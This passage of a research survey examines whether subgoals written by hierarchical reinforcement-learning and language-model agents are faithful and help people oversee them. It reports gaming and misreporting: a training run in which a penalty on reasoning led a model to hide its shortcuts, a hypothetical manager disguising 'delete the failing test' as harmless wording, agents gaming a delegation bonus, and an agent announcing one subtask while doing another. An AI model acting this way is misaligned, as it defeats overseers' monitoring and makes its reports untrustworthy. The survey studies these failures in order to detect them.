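*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines how training affects a probe's faithfulness. One test uses the language model Llama-2-7B and a probe that reads the decade of a person's birth. The experimenters take a prompt about someone born in the 1920s and replace the part of the activations that the probe reads with the same part from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If the probe has found what the model uses, the model's answer should change to the 1980s. The study finds that probes trained without regularisation, a constraint that favours simpler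 solutions, tend to pick features that fail such tests. But regularisation doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since Taufeeque and colleagues used it for their Sokoban probes in 2024 and those probes still picked up channels that didn't drive the moves.

A result from one large model may not hold for another. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for a place in a language model where information about a planned word is held and drives the output. Whether such a place forms depends on the model's size and architecture, and a model can hold information that looks like a plan without having one. An engineer who wants to read or overwrite a subgoal in a new model would therefore have to repeat both the search and the edits.

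## Subgoals named in words or symbols

Kobayashi and colleagues could replace a subgoal inside a network, but someone had to watch the ant to find out what the new subgoal meant. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing words for the subgoals first and then training a worker to follow them. The taxi agent's subtasks also had names, but these did not affect its routes because the agent did not receive them as input.

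### Two-word instructions in Minecraft

Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to handle coloured blocks in the building game Minecraft. People named each task with a skill and a colour, such as "find blue", which gave 24 tasks from four skills and six colours.

The agent learned one skill at a time, first finding a block (walking up to it), then getting a block, putting one down and stacking two of the same colour. At each stage, a switch in the new policy selected between giving a two-word instruction to the previous stage's policy and making a movement directly. When stacking two blue blocks, for example, the agent used the instructions "get blue", "find blue" and "put blue".

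By then the worker already followed such instructions, because in its own training stage it had earned 1 point for completing whichever task the words described. The new policy trained only on the familiar tasks until its average reward passed 0.9, and then started on the new ones. If it gave an impossible instruction, such as finding a block that wasn't there, it lost half a point and the game ended.

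An experiment by Shu and colleagues suggests how a policy can learn to ignore the words. They trained agents to get a block in rooms that contained no other blocks, and both a flat policy and the hierarchical one succeeded almost every time. When they added blocks of other colours, the flat policy's success rate fell to 29 per cent, while the hierarchical agent's was 94 per cent. The flat policy did not need the colour word in training, because the only block in the room was always the right one. The cleaning robot ignored its subgoal for the same reason. The hierarchical agent could rely on a worker that had already learned the colours.

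The instructions also reveal some failures. In one game the agent gave the same "find" instruction twice in a row because the worker hadn't finished it the first time. But when the switch picks a direct movement, the only description is something like "turn left", which doesn't show what the movement is for.

Names can also describe an agent's training better than its behaviour. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020), human experts divided practice games into subtasks with names like "BuildRefinery". The agent moved on from a subtask when its average reward passed a threshold or it had used up its share of the training. A person can easily follow the agent's progress through this list, but it doesn't on its own show which skill the finished agent is using at a given moment.

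### A manager that picks sentences

Two words aren't enough to describe how several objects should be arranged. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a worker to follow whole sentences. A typical instruction is "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?" The worker has to push simulated objects around until the answer is yes.

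A computer program supplied the language. It could describe a scene in sentences and check whether any given sentence was true of it. The worker's reward depended on this check:

reward = 1 if the instruction is true after the action and was false before it, and 0 otherwise

An untrained worker rarely carries out the instruction it is given, so Jiang and colleagues adapted hindsight replay to language. Suppose the worker is told to put a red ball behind a cube but pushes a green ball there instead. The program describes the result, and the worker learns from the attempt as if that description had been the instruction.

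The manager picks a sentence from a fixed list of 80, or 240 in a more varied world, and the worker follows it for five steps. The manager earns a reward only when the whole arrangement is right, which in one task means satisfying ten conditions at once. The agent solved all three main tasks, while an ordinary Q-network solved two and HIRO and option-critic made no useful progress.

Using sentences also helped the worker learn. It completed 21.5 instructions per 100 steps with sentences, but only 6.3 when the researchers replaced each sentence with a learned code containing the same information. They think this is because sentences share parts, so what the worker learns about "green" in one sentence helps it with others.

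These subgoals are probably faithful, because the worker trained separately from the manager and so couldn't learn to guess the instruction from the manager's habits. Counting how many of the experimenters' own instructions the worker completes is also a kind of overwriting test. But the worker was less reliable with unfamiliar instructions. When training left out every instruction with "red" in its first half, the worker completed 8.1 of those instructions per 100 steps, compared with 20.1 of the kind it had practised. A person can read both kinds equally well, so they couldn't tell from the wording that the worker was less reliable with one of them.

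A sentence is less specific than one of Director's pictures. "Red ball in front of blue cube" is true of many arrangements, so a reader can't tell exactly where the ball will stop. But the sentence includes only what matters to the subgoal, while Director's pictures also show irrelevant details.

### A tree of finished subtasks

An instruction covers only the present, but a program can also store symbols and search them. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) uses stored, searchable symbols to describe an agent's past and likely future. In one task, the agent must collect coffee and mail, in either order, and take them to an office. It earns 1 point on arrival and nothing before that.

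The designers give the agent, called ALCS, three labels (coffee, mail and office) and a function that detects when it has achieved one. They don't tell it which order works. The two levels learn separate values:

manager: Q(s, h, p)    worker: Q(s, p, a)

Here *h* is the list of subtasks finished so far, *p* is the next subtask and *a* is a movement. The manager learns from the task reward, and the worker earns 1 point for achieving *p*. Every movement updates the worker's values for all the labels. For example, a step that reaches the coffee counts as a success for "coffee" and as an ordinary step for "mail" and "office".

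During training, ALCS records every sequence of finished subtasks as a branch of a tree, along with any reward. It can then give a three-part explanation:

- The past is the agent's current position in the tree, such as "coffee collected".
- The present is the subtask the manager has just chosen, such as "mail".
- The future is the shortest recorded continuation that ended in a reward, such as "office".

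Han and colleagues compared this with a reward machine, a diagram of the orders in which subtasks can lead to a reward. The diagram shows that both coffee first and mail first will work, but not which the agent will choose. ALCS chose the shorter route, which was coffee first from one starting position and mail first from another, and its explanation changed to match.

The three parts differ in faithfulness. The manager uses the list of finished subtasks to make its choice, and the worker acts on the current subtask, but the future part comes from a separate search that the agent doesn't use to make choices. The separate search makes no difference once the agent has the coffee and is fetching the mail, since only the office is left.

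It could matter in another of their tasks, where the agent collects up to four packages. The agent gets 1 point at the office for each package and a bonus of 5 for all four. A well-trained agent that has one package and is going for a second should go on to collect the other two. But the search finds the shortest route to any reward, so it could predict that the agent will go to the office straight after the second package.

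### Discovering which subgoals depend on which

The ALCS tree records orders of subgoals that happened to occur. A subgoal graph shows which subgoals are necessary for others, so a person can use it to work out orders the agent has never tried. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, HRC, that learns such a graph by experiment.

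Their example is a craftsman who needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe and gets a reward only for the pickaxe. He knows what objects exist but not how they are related. HRC works as follows:

1. The craftsman practises until he can reliably get wood and stone, which don't require anything else.
2. He picks one of them, say stone, and gets it in many games to see what else becomes possible. He finds nothing, because a pickaxe also needs wood.
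3. He adds wood to the experiment. Pickaxes now sometimes appear, so he draws arrows from wood and stone to pickaxe.
4. He practises making pickaxes, using what he already knows about getting wood and stone.

In an intervention, the agent gets an object on purpose to see what follows. This gives better evidence that one object depends on another than seeing that the two tend to appear together, since both might depend on a third.

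To find the arrows, HRC tries to predict each object from the objects the agent already has. For the pickaxe, it could predict success whenever this sum is positive:

β₀ + β₁ × wood + β₂ × stone

Wood and stone are each 1 if the craftsman has them and 0 if he doesn't. With β₀ = −1.5 and the other two weights at 1, the sum is 0.5 when he has both and negative otherwise. If either material alone were enough, β₀ = −0.5 would work. A penalty on the weights makes HRC less likely to include objects that don't help the prediction. Khorasani and colleagues proved that, under their model, the right penalty leaves positive weights only on true requirements. Their experiments used a slightly different penalty that is easier to compute.

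HRC can choose its experiments by estimating which subgoal has the largest effect on the final goal, or which lies on the shortest path to it. In a tree of *n* subgoals where each branches into *b* others, the work required by this targeted search grows no faster than b log² n, while the work required when choosing at random grows at least as fast as b n². In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, every version of HRC learned faster than HAC and four other methods.

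On average, HRC's graphs still missed 6.0 arrows and included 6.3 false ones. An older method missed fewer, 4.2, but added 15.6 false ones. A false arrow could lead a person to expect the agent to fetch something it doesn't need, and a missing one could make a necessary trip look like a mistake.

Some arrows can't be found by any number of experiments. Suppose a table needs both wood and planks, and planks need wood. HRC assumes that an achieved subgoal stays achieved, so the craftsman can never have planks without having had wood, and he can't test whether the table needs wood in addition to the planks.

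The graph describes the game's rules, so a person can check it against the game. It helps with a question like the one about the kettle, because it shows what the craftsman might want the wood for. But if wood leads to several objects, the graph doesn't show which one he is going to make. To tell, a person also needs to know his current subgoal further up the graph.

### A value for each utterance

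Language-model agents write their actions as text, so they can easily write subgoals too. They produce this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A conversation can contain thousands of tokens, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which of them mattered.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, divide this problem between two levels. The upper level estimates the value of whole utterances, and the lower level learns which tokens to write. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit in language models, calls ArCHer the pioneering work on hierarchical credit for agents that act over several turns. Its main quantities are:

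Q(s, u) → r + γ V(s′)

V(s) → the average of Q(s, u) over utterances *u* that the current model would write

A(s, u) = Q(s, u) − V(s)

The state *s* is the conversation so far. The lower level's reward for an utterance is the advantage *A*, which measures how much better that utterance is than the model's usual ones.

In the game Twenty Questions, the agent loses 1 point for each turn in which it doesn't guess the hidden word. Suppose it expects to lose 12 more points, and then asks a question that reduces the expected loss from the next turn onwards to 10. With no discounting, Q is −1 − 10 = −11 and V is −12, so A is +1. Training then makes every token of that question more likely.

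ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took an ordinary token-by-token method more than 100,000. Much of the difference comes from reusing old conversations, which the ordinary method throws away.

The upper level's action in ArCHer is the utterance itself, so ArCHer doesn't produce subgoals. A person can see that the agent asked "Is it alive?" and that the question had a high value, but not what the agent planned to ask next.

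### One model that sets a subgoal and acts on it

The agent in Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, writes a subgoal before each action. A single language model acts as both manager and worker in ALFWorld, a household simulation described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. On each turn, the model receives the current state and its previous subgoal, and writes three things in order:

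1. The word SWITCH or KEEP.
2. The subgoal, which is new after SWITCH and copied after KEEP.
3. An action for the environment to carry out.

If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the subgoals might be to find a cup, clean it and put it away. The model writes these phrases itself, using what it has already learned about language. Nobody supplies them during training, and the only reward is for the task.

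Each kind of decision gets its own credit. Suppose the subgoal "find a cup" lasts for three turns, with no reward during that time and no discounting. The manager's value estimate is 0.5 when it sets the subgoal and 0.7 when it is about to set the next one, so the choice of subgoal gets a credit of 0.2. The worker's estimates at the start of the three turns are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6, and its last turn ends at the manager's new estimate of 0.7. The three actions therefore get +0.15, −0.05 and +0.10, which shows that the second one made things worse. (The full method also gives earlier decisions a share of the later changes.)

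For the choice between SWITCH and KEEP, the agent compares the value of setting a new subgoal with that of continuing with the old one:

gain = V_manager(s) − V_worker(s, old subgoal)

If the gain is positive, training makes switching more likely. Option-critic uses a similar comparison, and its options often shrink to a single step or never end. HiPER avoided both problems. It switched more and more often early in training, then settled into keeping each subgoal for several turns.

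Using a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 97.4 per cent of the household tasks and 83.3 per cent of the shopping tasks, compared with 90.8 and 75.2 per cent for the next-best method. The difference was larger on household tasks that involve moving two objects, at 95.5 per cent against 79.2 per cent.

Peng and colleagues describe the subgoals as clear and interpretable, and the switching pattern suggests that they last long enough to be informative. But the worker receives no reward specifically for achieving them. The model could write "find a cup" and walk to the cabinet instead, and training would discourage this only if it made the task less likely to succeed. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues rewarded their worker only when the instruction was fulfilled.

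HiPER's worker has all the information the manager had, including the task, so it can choose a sensible action without using the subgoal. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the worker follows the subgoal.

Named subtasks can also help assign credit without serving as instructions. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward for a whole run among a fixed list of subtasks, then concentrates each share around the step where a review of the run finds that the subtask affected the outcome. This gives a readable account of what the agent learned from, but not necessarily of what it was trying to do during the run.

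### Handing a subtask to another agent

Some systems pass the subgoal to a separate agent, so the text has to contain more of what the worker needs. *AOrchestra* (2026) defines exactly what a main agent sends to a subagent:

| Field | Content | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | Detailed directions for the subtask | Yes |
| Model | Which language model should do it | Yes |
| Context | Useful information from earlier attempts | No |
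| Tools | Which tools the subagent may use | No |

The message has no separate field for the subtask's purpose or the user's overall goal, though the main agent can include them in the instruction or context. As in feudal learning, someone who reads only the message may know what the subagent should do without knowing why.

Systems differ in which agents they train. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Puppeteer, in which a trained manager decides which subagent acts next. The manager learns from the team's final result, and a value network estimates how much each choice contributed. The subagents don't change during this training, so the manager can improve only by making better use of their existing skills.

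*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains both levels of a system that researches questions. The main agent tells each subagent what to investigate and what evidence to bring back, and each subagent returns a report. The main agent then writes the answer, and its credit depends on how good that answer is.

The system monitors what each subagent contributed and adjusts its credit when the contribution was clearly helpful or harmful. Otherwise, the subagent gets the same credit as the team. Giving every subagent the same credit would be unfair, because an attempt can fail despite a useful report, and a good main agent may correct a misleading report and still succeed.

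*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) lets subagents delegate too, producing a tree of copies of the same model. Each copy receives a reward for solving its own task and a bonus proportional to the fraction of its immediate children that solve theirs. If the bonus has a weight of 0.3 and two of three children succeed, a successful parent receives 1 + 0.3 × ⅔ = 1.2. A copy can therefore learn to delegate well even when the whole tree fails, but it might also learn to hand out easy subtasks to collect the bonus.

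### Testing whether the text is faithful

Success rates and sample transcripts can't show whether a written subgoal caused the actions that followed it. One test for HiPER would be to replace the subgoal "find a cup" with "find a plate" and see which object the agent looks for. If it still looks for a cup, the written subgoal may have no effect on its actions, or the agent may be correcting a subgoal that conflicts with the task, which still mentions a cup.

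A fairer test would use a task with two objects to fetch in either order. The experimenter could replace "fetch the book from the desk" with "fetch the book from the shelf", which is equally good for the task. If the agent still went to the desk, this would be evidence that the subgoal didn't drive its behaviour.

Separate subagents should depend more on the text, because it may be their only source of information about the subtask. Changing "check the 2024 accounts" to "check the 2025 accounts" should change which accounts the subagent opens. But a subagent can follow its instructions correctly and still return an inaccurate report, so a person who wants to know what happened has to check the subagent's actions as well as the instructions and the report.

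Training can also weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

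This result concerns a model's reasoning text, so it doesn't show that a manager's instructions to a worker are unfaithful. A model can take a shortcut without writing about it first, but a manager usually can't get a separate worker to do something without describing it. The result applies more closely to HiPER, where the same model writes the subgoal and chooses the action, although HiPER's training has no similar penalty on the text.

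The result suggests that penalising a manager for the wording of its subgoals would be risky. Suppose a manager fixing a program sometimes writes "delete the failing test". If training penalised that phrase, the manager might learn to write "tidy up the test folder" instead, and a subagent learning at the same time might learn to respond by deleting the test. The new subgoal would be readable and would still drive the subagent's behaviour, but it would not mean what a person would expect.

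Researchers could detect this by giving the same instruction to a copy of the subagent saved before the joint training. If the earlier copy tidied the folder and the jointly trained subagent deleted the test, the phrase would have acquired a meaning that only the trained agents shared.

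## Whether subgoals help people judge an agent

Overwriting a subgoal can show whether it drives a worker, but testing whether it helps people judge the agent requires a user study, and few researchers run one. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents found user studies in only 16. Dot-to-Dot's subgoals, for example, were never tested with people.

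The best evidence that subgoals help comes from a system that advised people rather than acting on its own. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) added subgoals to suggestions in a restaurant game and deliberately made some suggestions bad.

### Advice in a restaurant kitchen

The player is a chef who must prepare several meals and deliver each one by a set time. Different meals can need the same ingredient, and the chef can chop one thing while another cooks, so the best order is hard to work out. An adviser called Manager Molly recommends one action at a time. Molly's advice comes from a planner, a program that searches for the sequence of actions with the least delay. If the player does something else, the planner replans from there.

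Das and colleagues compared three kinds of advice:

| Kind of advice | Example |
|---|---|
| Action only | Chop the tomato |
| Causal links, which list what the action makes possible | Chop the tomato for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger |
| Subgoal | Chop the tomato for the salad |

They recruited 120 people online and removed 15 who made no effort to play. The other 105 formed seven groups of 15. Three groups had a reliable adviser, and three had a faulty one that was right about 85 per cent of the time. Within each set of three, each group received a different kind of advice. The last group had no adviser.

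Everyone played five games. The first was a tutorial and the second was for practice. The third and fourth had three meals each, one game with an Italian menu and the other with an Asian menu. The researchers warned the players that Molly might make poor suggestions and asked them to spot these. In the fifth game nobody had an adviser, as if the system had broken down.

The main measure of performance was the total delay:

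delay = Σ (time delivered − time due)

The sum runs over the meals. If three meals are due at times 20, 35 and 50, and the player delivers them at 22, 40 and 50, the delay is 2 + 5 + 0 = 7.

The groups with subgoals did best on most measures, but many of the differences were too small to rule out chance. The last column lists those that were statistically significant:

| Measure | Result | Significant differences |
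|---|---|---|
| Following good advice from the faulty adviser | Similarly high for all three kinds | None reported |
| Avoiding bad advice from the faulty adviser | Best with subgoals | Against both other kinds, but only in the Asian game |
| Delay while the adviser was available | Lowest with subgoals from the reliable adviser | Against no adviser and against causal links, in both games |
| Delay once advice had stopped | Lowest for the two groups that had seen subgoals | Only against people who had had faulty, action-only advice |

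Subgoals made little difference to whether people followed good advice, since most did so anyway. They helped people reject bad advice, which is probably more valuable, but the evidence comes from one game with 15 people in each group.

Das and colleagues found the last game particularly surprising, and conclude that even a faulty adviser can train people well if it names subgoals. The comparison supports a narrower claim, because the only group that did significantly worse had spent two games getting bad advice without reasons. That group may have picked up bad habits that the subgoals would have prevented. The study doesn't report a significant advantage over people who had never had an adviser, so it doesn't show that the subgoals taught players more than practice alone.

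In a separate study, 20 people watched 25 short videos of the chef at work and chose the kind of advice that best helped them understand the next action. They significantly preferred subgoals to causal links, and causal links to bare actions. But all the actions in the videos were correct, so the study doesn't show which kind of advice people would want when the adviser might be wrong.

### The kind of mistake a subgoal exposes

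Das and colleagues created all the faulty adviser's mistakes by replacing the right action with one for a different meal, due later. Suppose the salad is due first and the chef should be chopping lettuce, but Molly recommends chopping a tomato for the pasta. "Chop the tomato" alone looks like a sensible step towards the salad, but adding "for the pasta" lets the player see that Molly has moved on to the wrong meal.

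A subgoal is almost ideal for catching this mistake because the mistake is in the subgoal. It would help much less if Molly chose the right meal but the wrong step, such as taking the broth off the heat too soon. The advice would then be to finish cooking the broth for the soup. The player would see that the soup was due next, so they might trust the advice more.

Molly's labels were also always true. The program looked up which meal each recommended action belonged to, so even bad advice came with the correct meal. A learned agent's subgoals may not match what it does. The humanoid robot in Director jumped forward when its subgoal showed it standing with open arms, and the cleaning robot drove to the kitchen whatever its screen displayed. The restaurant study can't show how people would cope with labels that don't match the agent's behavior.

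The study's other limits are easier to fix. The researchers defined each subgoal in advance as a single meal, and all the players were new to the game. The players also chose every action themselves, so their task was to judge suggestions before acting on them. This differs from predicting what a robot will do next, although both tasks require some idea of what the action is for.

### What people work out by watching

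A display of subgoals is useful only if it tells people more than they could work out for themselves, and people are good at working out subgoals. In an experiment in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016), 29 people watched workers collect and deliver items in a simulated warehouse. Each delivery job had one or more hidden lists of items that a worker had to pick up on the way. Workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps to the trip, so an item a worker carried wasn't necessarily on a list.

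For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and then judged how many lists there were and what was on them. In one job, every worker made a detour to reach item 5. Participants correctly concluded that the list contained only item 5, although every worker had picked up other items too. In another job, no worker made a detour, but workers picked up items 1 and 3 too often for it to be a coincidence. Participants correctly inferred that there were two lists, with one of these items on each.

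The researchers compared these judgements with a mathematical model that extends the options of Sutton and colleagues. It assumes that a worker heading for item *g* usually makes efficient moves:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Q_g(s, a) is the value of move *a* for someone heading for *g*, and a higher β means fewer inefficient moves. The probability of a whole path under a given list is the product of the probabilities of its moves. A detour is very unlikely unless something on the list explains it. The model then infers the lists from the paths, giving higher probability to a few lists that explain many paths.

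Coincidences count as evidence in the same way. If a worker without a list passed one of three items at random on each trip, the chance of passing item 1 on all eight trips would be (1/3)⁸, or about 1 in 6,600. A list that includes item 1 is a much better explanation.

The model's answers closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.973. A version that considered each path separately reached 0.644. A rule that listed everything a worker picked up reached 0.495, and one that counted how often each combination of items appeared reached 0.267. People seem to look for an explanation that makes sense of all the paths together.

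This ability is limited when people judge a learned agent. The participants saw eight complete paths for each job, while someone deciding whether to stop a robot may have seen only part of one path. Their method also relies on the worker being efficient. In the Sokoban study, walking in circles gave the player's network time to compute, but an observer who assumed efficiency would look for a goal in that part of the warehouse. People would also find subgoals in the behaviour of Nachum and colleagues' shadow agent, which had none.

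### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure what people like but not whether the explanation helps them do anything. They recommend measuring what people can do with the explanation, and always including a group that receives none.

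Researchers can ask people to predict the agent's next action. The answers are easy to score, but people can often guess them, and a single step matters little in a task that takes hundreds. Researchers can also train several agents in the same world with different rewards, then ask people to tell which agent was trained on which reward. This tests whether people can identify an agent's overall goal. A third option is to ask people what would have to change in the world for the agent to act differently.

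Asking people to predict an agent's next subgoal falls between asking for its next step and asking for its overall goal. Gyevnar and Towers think this would be especially useful for long tasks, but they know of no objective way to establish an agent's true subgoal, so researchers may have to label the recordings by hand. A manager-worker agent makes this easier because its log contains the subgoals that the manager set, though these are the correct answers only if the worker follows them. If the screen already shows the subgoal, people can simply read the answer, so it would be better to ask where the agent will be in ten steps.

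Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different overall goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose its life as fast as possible. A hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
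|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map, which highlights what most affects the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers were little better than guesses when they used the description. When they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. Based on ratings alone, the two explanations would have seemed about equally good.

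The two explanations that covered the future helped people more than the two that covered only the next action. This is consistent with the case for subgoals, which also give information about the future. But the list of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, because it was the only agent with negative expected rewards. People did better than guessing on all four goals with the video alone, but people who had the video were still wrong nearly half the time.

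Ratings and accuracy sometimes agree. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked 81 people whether an agent would go up or down around an obstacle. The researchers designed the first round so that everybody got it wrong and had something to learn. Some people then read an explanation that named the source of danger, for example that the lower route passed close to dangerous blue squares. In this group, 85.7 per cent got both of the next two rounds right, compared with 66.7 per cent of people who saw average Q-values for the two routes, 63.2 per cent who saw a map of values and 55 per cent who saw no explanation. Only the difference from no explanation was significant. People who called their explanation useful also tended to predict correctly.

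### Describing an agent and predicting it

People can also understand an agent's general approach without being able to predict its next move. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested this with 124 people who had no training in AI. They watched an agent choose which of four objects to attack in a simple strategy game. One group saw reward bars, which split the value of each attack into parts such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. Another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

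At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). If the explanations had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about 1 in 200 studies. People who had seen only one kind did not score significantly higher than those who had seen neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who had seen reward bars scored higher on average than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the advantage for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

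The bars also helped a few people find a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. It had learned these estimates while it was still making random moves, some of which hit friends, and they remained after the random moves stopped. Eight people noticed that the agent was predicting penalties for something it no longer did, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Watching the agent play would hardly have revealed this, because its choices looked good.

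The results for predictions were much less clear. Before each of 14 decisions, the participants guessed what the agent would attack, using what they had learned from earlier explanations. No group was consistently best, and nobody improved much over time. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without any explanation were right, so explanations had little room to help. At one decision, 77 per cent of all participants were wrong because they expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friend.

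At three other decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst and those with none did best. Some people with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Showing a subgoal, its value, the alternatives and a belief map on the same screen could cause similar problems.

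People often inspect an agent to find a fault, so finding faults is a more practical test than predicting the next move. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial in which 70 people, about half of whom get explanations, try to identify which features of an agent's surroundings led it to do something unexpected. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 people with some knowledge of computing look for the event that makes a faulty agent's behaviour change. Either task would suit subgoals, because a fault in the manager should show up as a strange subgoal, and a fault in the worker as a failure to carry out a sensible one.

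### A learned agent that announces its subtasks

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, showed people the subgoals of a learned manager-worker agent. The study had 38 people play Overcooked, the cooking game that inspired the restaurant study, with the agent as their partner. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), which introduced the agent's design, explains why the game needs coordination. The team earns 20 points for each soup, and two players waste time if they both fetch a dish for the same soup or bump into each other.

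The agent's manager chooses among twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and each choice determines which worker policy controls the next movement. Fourteen people read the subtasks on the screen, ten heard them from a synthetic voice, and fourteen got no messages. Eight students who were shown every choice found the stream of messages overwhelming, so in the main study the agent announced a subtask only when it seemed relevant, such as when the player was in its way, and at most once every six seconds.

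The messages didn't raise scores. People without them averaged 125 points and people with them 114, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with messages improved faster over the four games, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6, but this difference wasn't significant either. They started lower and ended about even, so the messages may have slowed them down at first instead of speeding up their learning.

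The only clear effect was on how people felt about the agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who heard the voice rated their bond with the agent at 3.23, compared with 4.26 for those who read the messages and 4.65 for those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha think this is because people took a spoken "I'll get the soup" as a promise, but the manager chooses a subgoal again at every step of the game, so the agent might abandon the soup a moment later. One player who read the messages noticed in the last two games that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another, and started watching its actions instead. Some others hardly noticed the text, which may be why it did less harm. The quality of the synthetic voice may also have affected the ratings.

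In Liu and Jing's grid world, an agent that could drop its subtasks earned more reward but was harder to predict. The announcements were easy to read, and by design each subtask controlled the worker when the manager chose it. But an announcement could be out of date well before the next one appeared. A readable and faithful subgoal can therefore still be a poor guide to what the agent will do in the next few seconds.

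The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit, and most were experienced gamers who may not have needed help. It measured scores, workload and opinions, but not whether people could predict what the agent would do. A higher score would have been only indirect evidence of understanding, since a player can score well by ignoring the agent and working around it.

*HiBRIDGE* (2026) includes a prediction test, though its hierarchical robot learned from recorded conversations rather than from rewards. The robot talks with groups of people, and it decides first whether to take the initiative or respond, then what kind of thing to say, and then whom to address. Twenty people compared explanations that gave a reason for each decision with explanations that gave one reason for the final choice. They preferred the step-by-step version in 45 of 80 comparisons and the single reason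 in 23. Neither version helped them predict what the robot would do, which a study that asked only about preference would have missed. The researchers suggest that several replies were often equally plausible, which would make prediction hard with any explanation.

The evidence from summaries of a whole task is more encouraging. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several learned agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with a summary designed to show this coordination than with separate diagrams of each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. People can evidently use information about tasks and their order, at least when they have time to study it and the questions are about that same information.

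### The experiment that is missing

No study yet seems to have compared how well people predict the same learned agent's behavior with its real subgoals, with false ones and with none. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could record a manager-worker agent, pause each recording shortly after the manager sets a subgoal, and ask people where the agent will be in ten steps or which object it will touch next. Everyone would see the same recordings, but one group would also see the real subgoal, another would see a subgoal from a different moment, and a third would see none.

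The false subgoals matter because they show whether people rely on the display at all. Suppose people with true subgoals predict no better than people with none. They may be ignoring the display, or they may be reading it and finding that it tells them what they had already guessed. False subgoals would separate these cases:

| True subgoals, compared with none | False subgoals, compared with none | Likely explanation |
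|---|---|---|
| Better | Worse | People rely on the display, and it helps when it is right |
| Same | Worse | People rely on it, but it adds nothing to what they can see |
| Same | Same | People ignore the display or can't use it |
| Better | Same | People use it when it fits the behaviour and reject it when it doesn't |
| Better | Better | Something other than the content helps, such as paying closer attention |

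The fourth result would most reassure anyone who wants to use subgoals to supervise an agent. The second would be worrying, because the display could mislead people without ever helping them.

The researchers would first have to overwrite the agent's subgoals and check that its behaviour changed to match. Without this check, a "true" subgoal might match the manager's log without guiding the agent's behaviour, and the cleaning robot's screen would pass the experiment. The participants also shouldn't find out after each answer whether they were right, because they would soon learn which display to distrust, as the Overcooked player did.

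A second part could test whether people can find faults. The researchers would damage the worker so that it sometimes fetched an onion when its subgoal was a dish, or damage the manager so that it set a dish as the subgoal when no soup was cooking. People shown the true subgoals should more easily tell which level was at fault. The researchers would have to leave false subgoals out of this part, because nobody could distinguish a faulty worker from a faulty display.

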